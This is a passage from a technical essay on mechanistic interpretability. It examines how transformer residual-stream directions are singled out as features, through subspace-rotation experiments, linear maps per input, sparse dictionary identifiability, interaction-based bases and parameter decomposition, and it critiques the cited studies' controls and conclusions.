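On this test, dictionary directions beat random directions matched for covariance, but the result covers only the 33 most active entries of one dictionary, at one layer of one model. The evidence for contrastive directions is broader, because their exponents stayed above 2 in five other models and under many changes to the setup. The interval for MELBO overlaps with those of the controls.

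Later layers do single out contrastive directions, but only weakly. An even mixture of these directions needs a 6.2% longer step, compared with the 41% that independent thresholds would require. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the true features to have higher exponents, because their candidate directions only approximate those features. In a two-layer toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But that network has binary features and an unusual activation function, so we can't use it to estimate how much to correct the exponents from language models.

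A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions that maximize the exponent and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also mention that the plateaus might instead arise because later layers push unusual stream vectors back toward the curved region that real ones occupy, without correcting each feature separately.

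### Scrambling the directions of greatest variance

Much larger differences appear when researchers disturb whole subspaces. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, removes each stream vector's component along the unembedding row of the token the model is about to predict, then divides what remains into three subspaces. D contains the directions in which the vectors for different prompts vary most, S contains those with the next most variation, and F contains the rest.

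Guda chose a random rotation within a subspace and applied it at every generated token, at about 70% of the model's depth. The experiment used ten instruction-tuned models and 80 story openings. Guda compared the resulting text with the text the same model writes without the rotation, choosing the most likely token each time. A frame shift means the model starts a different kind of response, such as advice about writing instead of a story.

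| Subspace | Dimensions | Tokens before the first change | Frame shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| S | 16 | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| Leading directions of F | 33–51 | 6.52 | 6.5% |
| Random | 12 | 22.86 | 1.5% |

The averages leave out texts that never changed. Guda concludes that D controls how a response is framed, while S affects how it continues.

The random control has as many dimensions as D but not as much variance. Let $c$ be the part of the stream vector inside a subspace and $Q$ a random rotation there. The rotation moves the stream by

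$$\lVert Qc - c\rVert \approx \sqrt2\,\lVert c\rVert.$$

A random 12-dimensional subspace of a stream of width 4,096 contains on average 0.3% of the vector's squared length, so rotating it moves the vector by only about 8% of its length. The leading directions of F contain 23–31% of F's squared length, and rotating them moves F by 68–79% of its length. Guda chose D for its even greater variance per dimension. The random rotation was therefore a much smaller disturbance. This alone could explain why the text changed so much later, so the comparison doesn't show that later layers give D a special role beyond its size.

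The size of the disturbance could also explain the delay between D and S. When a model always picks the most likely token, a weak disturbance changes the text only where two tokens have nearly equal scores, which may not happen for several tokens. This explanation doesn't require S to hold information about later tokens. A change at the first token also leaves more room for a different kind of response, which may account for some of the frame shifts. The similar results for S and the leading directions of F fit this explanation, because the directions of F have less variance per dimension but span two to three times as many dimensions. A random subspace scaled to move the stream equally far would be a better control.

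Guda calls the direction of the predicted token a privileged anchor, partly because it lies 84–87 degrees from the main directions of variance, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. A comparison with ordinary principal component analysis gives better support. The vectors for different prompts form tighter clusters in D than in F, and this contrast was stronger in Guda's subspaces than in ordinary principal subspaces for all ten models and all three sets of prompts. The ordinary subspaces showed on average 80% of the contrast for prompts of nearly the same form, but only 46% for the most varied prompts. Removing the predicted token's direction seems to reveal structure that ranking by variance alone partly misses. But Guda acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of that direction, and that anchoring the analysis to a runner-up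 token or a random direction might recover the same ordering. The scrambling experiment doesn't settle this, because it doesn't change the predicted token's direction.

In another of the paper's comparisons, scrambling all of F once at an early layer changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 2.8, compared with 0.047 for halving F. Guda takes this as evidence that direction matters more than magnitude, but scrambling also moves F almost three times as far as halving it does. And because F contains more than 98% of the dimensions, halving it mostly shortens the stream vector, a change that the next normalization largely undoes.

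Rotating D once at an early layer turned it by more than 100 degrees, yet in the seven models without a mixture of experts, D was near the output within two degrees of its original direction. Guda describes this as repair by later layers. Those layers may be correcting the error, or they may only be adding much larger vectors. If D's component grows fiftyfold, an error of 1.41 times its original length turns it by only about 1.6 degrees, even if no layer removes any of the error.

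### A linear map for every input

The steps in these experiments are often large, and ordinary text may use less of the network's nonlinearity. Golden shows in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* that linear maps can exactly reproduce a language model's final vector if the maps can differ for each input. The method works because each nonlinear step multiplies something linear by a factor that depends on the input. The factor is one over the root mean square in RMSNorm, the sigmoid in SiLU, and the attention weights in an attention head. If we freeze these factors at their values for one text, only linear operations remain.

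The result is one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, with

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i,$$

where the $x_i$ are the token embeddings and $y$ is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. In Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this sum matched the model's own vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$.

The function $f(t) = t^2$ shows why this doesn't make a model linear. If we write it as $t \cdot t$ and freeze one factor at 3, we get $3t$, which correctly gives 9 at $t = 3$. At $t = 4$ it gives 12 instead of 16, so that input needs the map $4t$, and no single linear map fits every input. The frozen map isn't a good local approximation either. At $t = 3.1$ it gives 9.3, while the true value is 9.61 and the first-order Taylor approximation around 3 gives 9.6. Golden likewise notes that the matrices are accurate only for the text they were computed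 from and that even a nearby input needs new ones.

However nonlinear the network is, an exact matrix exists for any single nonzero input $x$, because $yx^T/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ to any chosen output $y$. Golden's matrices are more informative because they contain the attention weights and gates that the model used. Most of their effect comes from a few singular vectors, which often correspond to recognizable tokens. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the input-side vectors corresponded to variants of "bridge" and "Marin", and the output-side vectors corresponded to candidate next tokens such as "most" and "first".

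Even so, the matrices depend on which factor we freeze. Suppose a gated neuron multiplies the readings 2 and 3. We can freeze the first and describe the neuron as twice the second reading, or freeze the second and describe it as three times the first. Both descriptions give 6, but they use different functionals of the stream. Since we can absorb any invertible change of basis into the matrices, we can't determine from the exact match which functionals the network singles out. We can learn that from how the frozen factors change from one input to another.

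Golden also reports that multiplying the ordinary matrix of first derivatives by the input gives a result far from the model's output. This gap mostly reflects how the functions scale rather than how strongly nonlinear they are. RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input, so multiplying its derivative matrix by the input gives zero, even though its output isn't zero.

### What near-linearity would mean for the constraint

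Measuring how close a layer is to linear requires fitting one matrix to many inputs and testing it on new ones. The skip connection can make the result misleading. If a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream vector, predicting no change leaves an error of only 1% of the squared length. The layer would seem 99% linear even if everything it added were nonlinear. A more informative test checks the fit on what the layer adds, or replaces the layer with the fitted matrix and measures how much the model's loss rises.

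The layers may also look more linear one at a time than they are together. Janiak and colleagues found jumps on the paths between prompts with different meanings, so the layers after the first, taken together, aren't close to linear on those paths. However, most points on the paths aren't vectors that any text produced. Between similar prompts, a straight line was a good description.

If a layer were nearly linear on real text, its nonlinearity would still fix the same functionals in principle, but less firmly. Suppose that it adds

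$$Lx + \varepsilon N(x),$$

where $N$ is nonlinear and $\varepsilon$ is small. The linear part works equally well with any set of hidden directions, so rewriting the layer in another hidden basis causes an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, as with the leaky ReLU of slope 0.9. A researcher who compares two descriptions of such a layer, or a training process that chooses between them, would have little to go on.

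A small nonlinear part can still change the output a great deal. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 9.9, a nonlinear contribution of 0.2 to the second is only about 2% of its score but changes the prediction. But strong nonlinearity needn't favour any particular directions. In the experiments of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, mixtures of random directions needed almost no extra step to cross the same kind of threshold. Normalization is also nonlinear, but it doesn't single out any axes.

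An average over a whole layer also hides differences between neurons. We can mix the rows of ReLU neurons that never switch off on real text, but not those of neurons that often switch on and off. A layer could therefore be 95% linear overall and still contain neurons whose functionals are fixed.

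## Sparsity and other preferences that can pick directions where computation does not

When a layer is nearly linear, its nonlinearity gives researchers little reason to prefer one set of directions. They usually choose one anyway by looking for a sparse description, in which only a few directions are active at once. The eigenvectors of an attention head's product $W_O W_V$ are already one exception to the claim that only nonlinear operations can single out directions. Sparsity is a broader exception because it can single out more directions than the stream has dimensions, even in a fully linear network.

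The source of the preference determines what we can learn about the network from such a choice. The preference may come from a pattern in the data, from training that rewards certain weights or activations, or only from the person describing the network, who wants a short description.

### When sparse codes are unique

Suppose every stream vector is an exact sum of dictionary entries with at most $k$ nonzero strengths. If any $2k$ entries are linearly independent, each vector has only one such set of strengths. If a vector had two different sets, subtracting one from the other would give a sum of at most $2k$ entries, with nonzero strengths, that equals zero, which linear independence rules out.

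The dictionary itself is identifiable under stronger conditions. Every set of $k$ entries must occur together on some inputs, and their strengths must vary enough to fill the subspace that these entries span. Then any other dictionary of the same size that represents each data point using at most $k$ entries has the same directions, up to order and scale. With $k = 1$, the data lie on separate lines through the origin, and each line is a feature direction. With $k = 2$, the data lie on planes, and two planes that share a feature intersect along that feature's line.

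The preference here comes from the data. The result doesn't depend on later layers, and it needs no inner product, since a change of basis moves the lines and planes along with the stream. But real text falls far short of its conditions. For a dictionary of 49,152 entries, or 64 per dimension in a stream of width 768, there are about $5 \times 10^{114}$ ways to choose 32 active entries. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary may still be unique when they fail, though this isn't guaranteed.

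The three unit vectors at 120 degrees also fall outside the guarantee when two of them are active, because no four vectors in a plane are independent. The activation (1.5, 0.866) has the codes $(2+t,\, 1+t,\, t)$, and these are four of them:

| Code | Nonzero strengths | Sum of absolute strengths |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, −1, −2) | 2 | 3 |

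If strengths can be negative, three solutions tie for the fewest nonzero strengths, and (1, 0, −1) has the smallest sum of absolute values. If strengths can't be negative, $t$ must be at least zero, and (2, 1, 0) is best by both criteria. The three arrows divide the plane into three sectors, and each vector inside a sector can be written in exactly one way as a sum of positive multiples of the two arrows at the sector's edges.

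The ReLU in a sparse autoencoder's encoder excludes negative strengths. This nonlinearity helps choose the code, but it is part of the researcher's tool, not the transformer. If an earlier layer did compute the strengths 3, 2 and 1, the autoencoder's code would misdescribe what that layer computed, even though it would be the sparsest non-negative description of the vector.

### Why Gaussian data don't help

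Now suppose that two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and independent strengths from a standard normal distribution. The probability density of the activation $x$ is proportional to

$$e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the vector's length. Along any other pair of perpendicular axes, the strengths are also independent and normal, so no amount of data can reveal which pair generated it. The same happens with $d$ features whose directions aren't perpendicular. If they are the columns of $\Phi$, the covariance is $\Phi\Phi^T$, and replacing $\Phi$ by $\Phi Q$ leaves it unchanged for every rotation $Q$. A normal distribution with mean zero has no structure beyond its covariance.

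Sparse features can have the same covariance as Gaussian ones, but we can still identify their directions. Suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs, with a normally distributed strength scaled so that its variance over all inputs is 1. The kurtosis is then 30 along each feature direction but 16.5 along the diagonal between two features. In the Gaussian case, it is 3 along both.

Assumptions other than sparsity can also pick out directions. Independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, can recover up to $d$ directions if their strengths are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed. For example, it works for independent strengths spread evenly between −1 and 1, even though these are almost never zero.

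### Sparse interactions and the Local Interaction Basis

One can also look for sparsity in how the features of one layer affect those of the next. Suppose a linear layer turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(3x_1, x_2)$, so that each output depends on one input. In the basis of the diagonal arrows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same layer has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and each output depends on both inputs. A preference for few connections would select the original axes.

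This works only because the input and output share a basis. If we could choose the two bases separately, we could make any layer look sparse, just as we could with general changes of coordinates. Without a shared basis, sparse interactions are informative only if the choice of bases is restricted in some other way.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, use the data's covariance for this purpose. They assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions and work backward from the last layer:

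1. They centre the activations, rotate them onto their principal components and discard directions with almost no variance. They rescale the remaining directions so that the covariance matrix becomes the identity.
2. For many inputs, they compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer's directions. They stack all these matrices into one tall matrix and rotate the activations onto its right singular vectors.
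3. They discard directions that hardly affect the next layer and scale the others by their singular values, which measure the size of the effect.

Rescaling the stream by its covariance leaves every rotation equally good, as with Gaussian data, and the Jacobian's singular vectors then determine one. Singular vectors usually depend on the coordinates in which the stream is stored, but here the covariance supplies the inner product. Changing the stream's original basis therefore only rotates the rescaled stream, and the singular vectors rotate with it. The method would also work on a linear layer if its singular values differ.

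To test the result, Bushnaq and colleagues removed as many connections between features as they could without much loss of performance. In small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the new basis always needed fewer connections than principal components. It also concentrated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer. When they set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. In five transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five, but across the MLP in only three.

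The method didn't carry over well to GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80–95% of the connections in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had a slight, noisy advantage. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others were hard to interpret, and principal components were no harder. In a language model with 1 million parameters, the new basis did have consistently sparser interactions across the attention layers and MLPs. They suspect that the assumption of at most $d$ features was wrong for language models. They also had no proof that their rotation gives the sparsest interactions over a whole dataset, so the failure doesn't rule out a basis with sparse interactions.

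### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, drop the limit on the number of features. They train one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output. Each keeps only the $k$ largest strengths per token, usually 32. The loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,$$

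apart from constant factors, where $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output. The entry $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output strength $i$ with respect to input strength $j$. Only 32 × 32 entries can be nonzero for any token, which makes the calculation affordable. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. With a suitable $\lambda$, reconstruction was only slightly worse and automated interpretability scores were about the same. Many pairs of dictionaries can therefore describe the activations almost equally well, and the penalty selects a pair with fewer connections. Researchers choose to prefer fewer connections, but the penalty exposes structure that training produced. The Jacobians were much sparser in trained models than in the same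 models with random weights, and the penalty also made a larger relative difference in the trained models.

Farnik and colleagues conclude that the MLP is mostly linear in these dictionaries. When they lowered one input strength by 1, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in an output strength for 97.7% of input-output pairs. If the MLP is this close to linear, the directions depend mostly on the penalty and little on the activation function.

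But changing one strength at a time can't show that, because even a product of two strengths is linear in each separately. Testing for linearity would require changing several strengths together.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts and looks for sparsity in which parts the network needs for each input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) with three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any input, and each should be simple, which they measure by the ranks of its matrices. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including the individual features of a small network with superposition.

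A linear example shows how these requirements choose directions. Suppose a layer's weight matrix is the identity in two dimensions. It splits into two matrices of rank one along the coordinate axes, but also along the diagonals:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

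If every input is a multiple of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the split along the axes needs one part per input and the diagonal split needs two. If every input is a multiple of either (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. The weights are the same in both cases, so the choice of split depends on the data and the researcher's preference for using few parts. The weights still limit which parts are needed, because a layer that ignored the second coordinate would need no part for it, however much structure the data had there.

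The original method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a more scalable version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends it to small transformers. The newest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), decomposes all of a 67-million-parameter language model except its embedding and unembedding.

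This version expresses each weight matrix as a sum of parts $uv^T$, where $v^T$ is a functional that reads the matrix's input and $u$ is the vector the part writes. The method therefore selects functionals on the residual stream for $W_{\text{in}}$ and directions in it for $W_{\text{out}}$. There can be more parts than dimensions.

A second network estimates how necessary each part is for each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each part by a factor between its $g$ and 1, drawing some factors at random and choosing others to change the output as much as possible. It trains the parts and the estimates so that the output hardly changes under these multiplications. A penalty on $g$ keeps the number of necessary parts small.

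Testing many combinations of parts discourages inventing a separate part for each kind of input, because if one part copied some of another's work for a special case, switching both on would produce too large an output. In one test, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a wider and sparser one, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

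In the main experiment, about 205 of the roughly 10,000 parts in use were necessary at each token. With only those parts switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had passed after 12% of its training compute. A stronger search for damaging combinations of weakened parts found some that changed the output completely, even though it weakened only parts that had been judged unnecessary to some degree.

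Which parts the method selects also depends on how it measures simplicity. Two unrelated mechanisms that are never active together can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty for parts that are necessary too often, but they say they lack a principled measure of simplicity. A commenter on *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, a post announcing the method, notes that the method would have trouble separating mechanisms that are active on every token.

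Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, call parameter decompositions "otherwise nonunique" and tie each part to the activation features it reads or writes. This let them apply the idea to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model, but it also reintroduces any ambiguity in the activation features.

Developers can instead train a model to prefer sparse weights. Rotating a row (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 2.12), which has the same length but twice as many nonzero weights. A penalty on squared weights is the same for both rows, but a requirement that most weights be zero favours the stored axes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that 12–31% of the weights in a transformer with sparse weights had a single short description of what they are for. This doesn't show that ordinary transformers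 have such axes.

### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

A penalty on activity can align features with neurons even if the network reads them linearly. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington et al., 2022) proves this for a linear model whose neurons represent several factors, such as an object's position and colour. The neurons' activities can't be negative, and a linear readout must be able to predict the data from them. A constraint on the variance keeps the activities from all shrinking to zero. Under these conditions, each neuron responds to at most one factor in the representations with the lowest energy, which is the average of $\lVert z\rVert^2$ for the activity vector $z$.

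Two factors $e_1$ and $e_2$, each spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, show why. If each neuron represents one factor, the activities are $e_1 + 1$ and $e_2 + 1$, where the constants keep them from becoming negative. If the neurons represent the diagonals, the activities are

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{\sqrt2} + \sqrt2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e_1 - e_2}{\sqrt2} + \sqrt2.$$

The constants must be larger because both factors can be extreme at once. The energy is 2.67 with one factor per neuron and 4.67 with the mixtures, although a linear readout can recover the factors equally well from both. If activities could be negative, no constants would be needed, and both versions would have an energy of 0.67.

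In this example, the preferred version depends on which combinations of values occur, not on whether the factors are independent. A correlation wouldn't change which version is preferred as long as all four combinations of extreme values remained possible. But if $|e_1| + |e_2|$ never exceeded 1, the mixtures would need constants of only 0.71 and would be preferred.

The preference for axes here comes from training combined with a property of the data. The residual stream doesn't meet the conditions, since its coordinates can be negative. The hidden layer of an MLP with ReLU does have non-negative activities. Its activation function already distinguishes the axes, but this doesn't make features line up with them. An energy cost could, and Whittington and colleagues found similar alignment in simulations of nonlinear networks with several layers, but developers don't usually penalize activity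 when they train language models.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

A sparse description may fit the activations well but describe the computation poorly. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that methods that look at one layer's activations in isolation are likely to produce such descriptions. It distinguishes features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

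Suppose a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as unrelated. Its activations will still reflect the curve, and a dictionary may assign features to pieces of it. The activations can also contain by-products of the computation. If ten ReLU neurons together approximate $x^2$ and the next matrix reads just their weighted sum, only one functional on their ten-dimensional space matters, and the activations alone don't show which one.

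In a third example, a stream represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with an entry for each of the four objects needs one active entry per input, while one with entries for red, blue, square and circle needs two, so a sparse autoencoder will favour the first. Sparsity doesn't always favour such combinations, though. If three features are active in each of two groups, describing every pair takes nine active entries, and describing the features separately takes six. In the discussion below the essay, its authors acknowledge this but add that a network's features need not form the sparsest dictionary in either case.

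Others reply that researchers can test a feature by changing it and observing the output. This test can expose a feature that has no effect, but a direction close to the right one will often pass too. Some also reply that several levels of description can be useful, and that a researcher who finds "red square" has still learned something about what the network represents. This is a good defence of the dictionary as a summary, but it doesn't show that later layers use the dictionary's entries.

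A stronger defence is that a short description is evidence about the mechanism. Braun and colleagues appeal to the minimum description length principle, which says that the shortest description of the data is the best one. Activations are unlikely to be sums of a few directions by coincidence, so if a short description fits them, something must have caused the pattern. But the cause could be the text rather than what the network learned. Farnik and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which ordinary sparse autoencoders scored about as well on automated interpretability with randomly initialized transformers as with trained ones. A random transformer hasn't learned any features, so this score can't show that a dictionary reflects learned computation.

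The reply is stronger when the description includes the computation. The difference in Jacobian sparsity between trained and random models is evidence of this kind. The essay itself proposes defining the features of the model by finding the decomposition that makes the network's causal graph as simple as possible. Both sides therefore rely on short descriptions but differ over what the description has to cover. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly concede that the short list of weights in use, which their 2026 method looks for, is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

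In the coloured-shapes example, the two kinds of description lead to different choices of dictionary. The dictionary of four objects describes the activations with fewer active entries. But if later layers read red, blue, square and circle separately, each reading depends on two object entries, which makes eight connections, while the dictionary of colours and shapes needs only four. If a later neuron switches on only for red squares, the dictionary of objects needs one connection, while the dictionary of colours and shapes needs two connections and a threshold.
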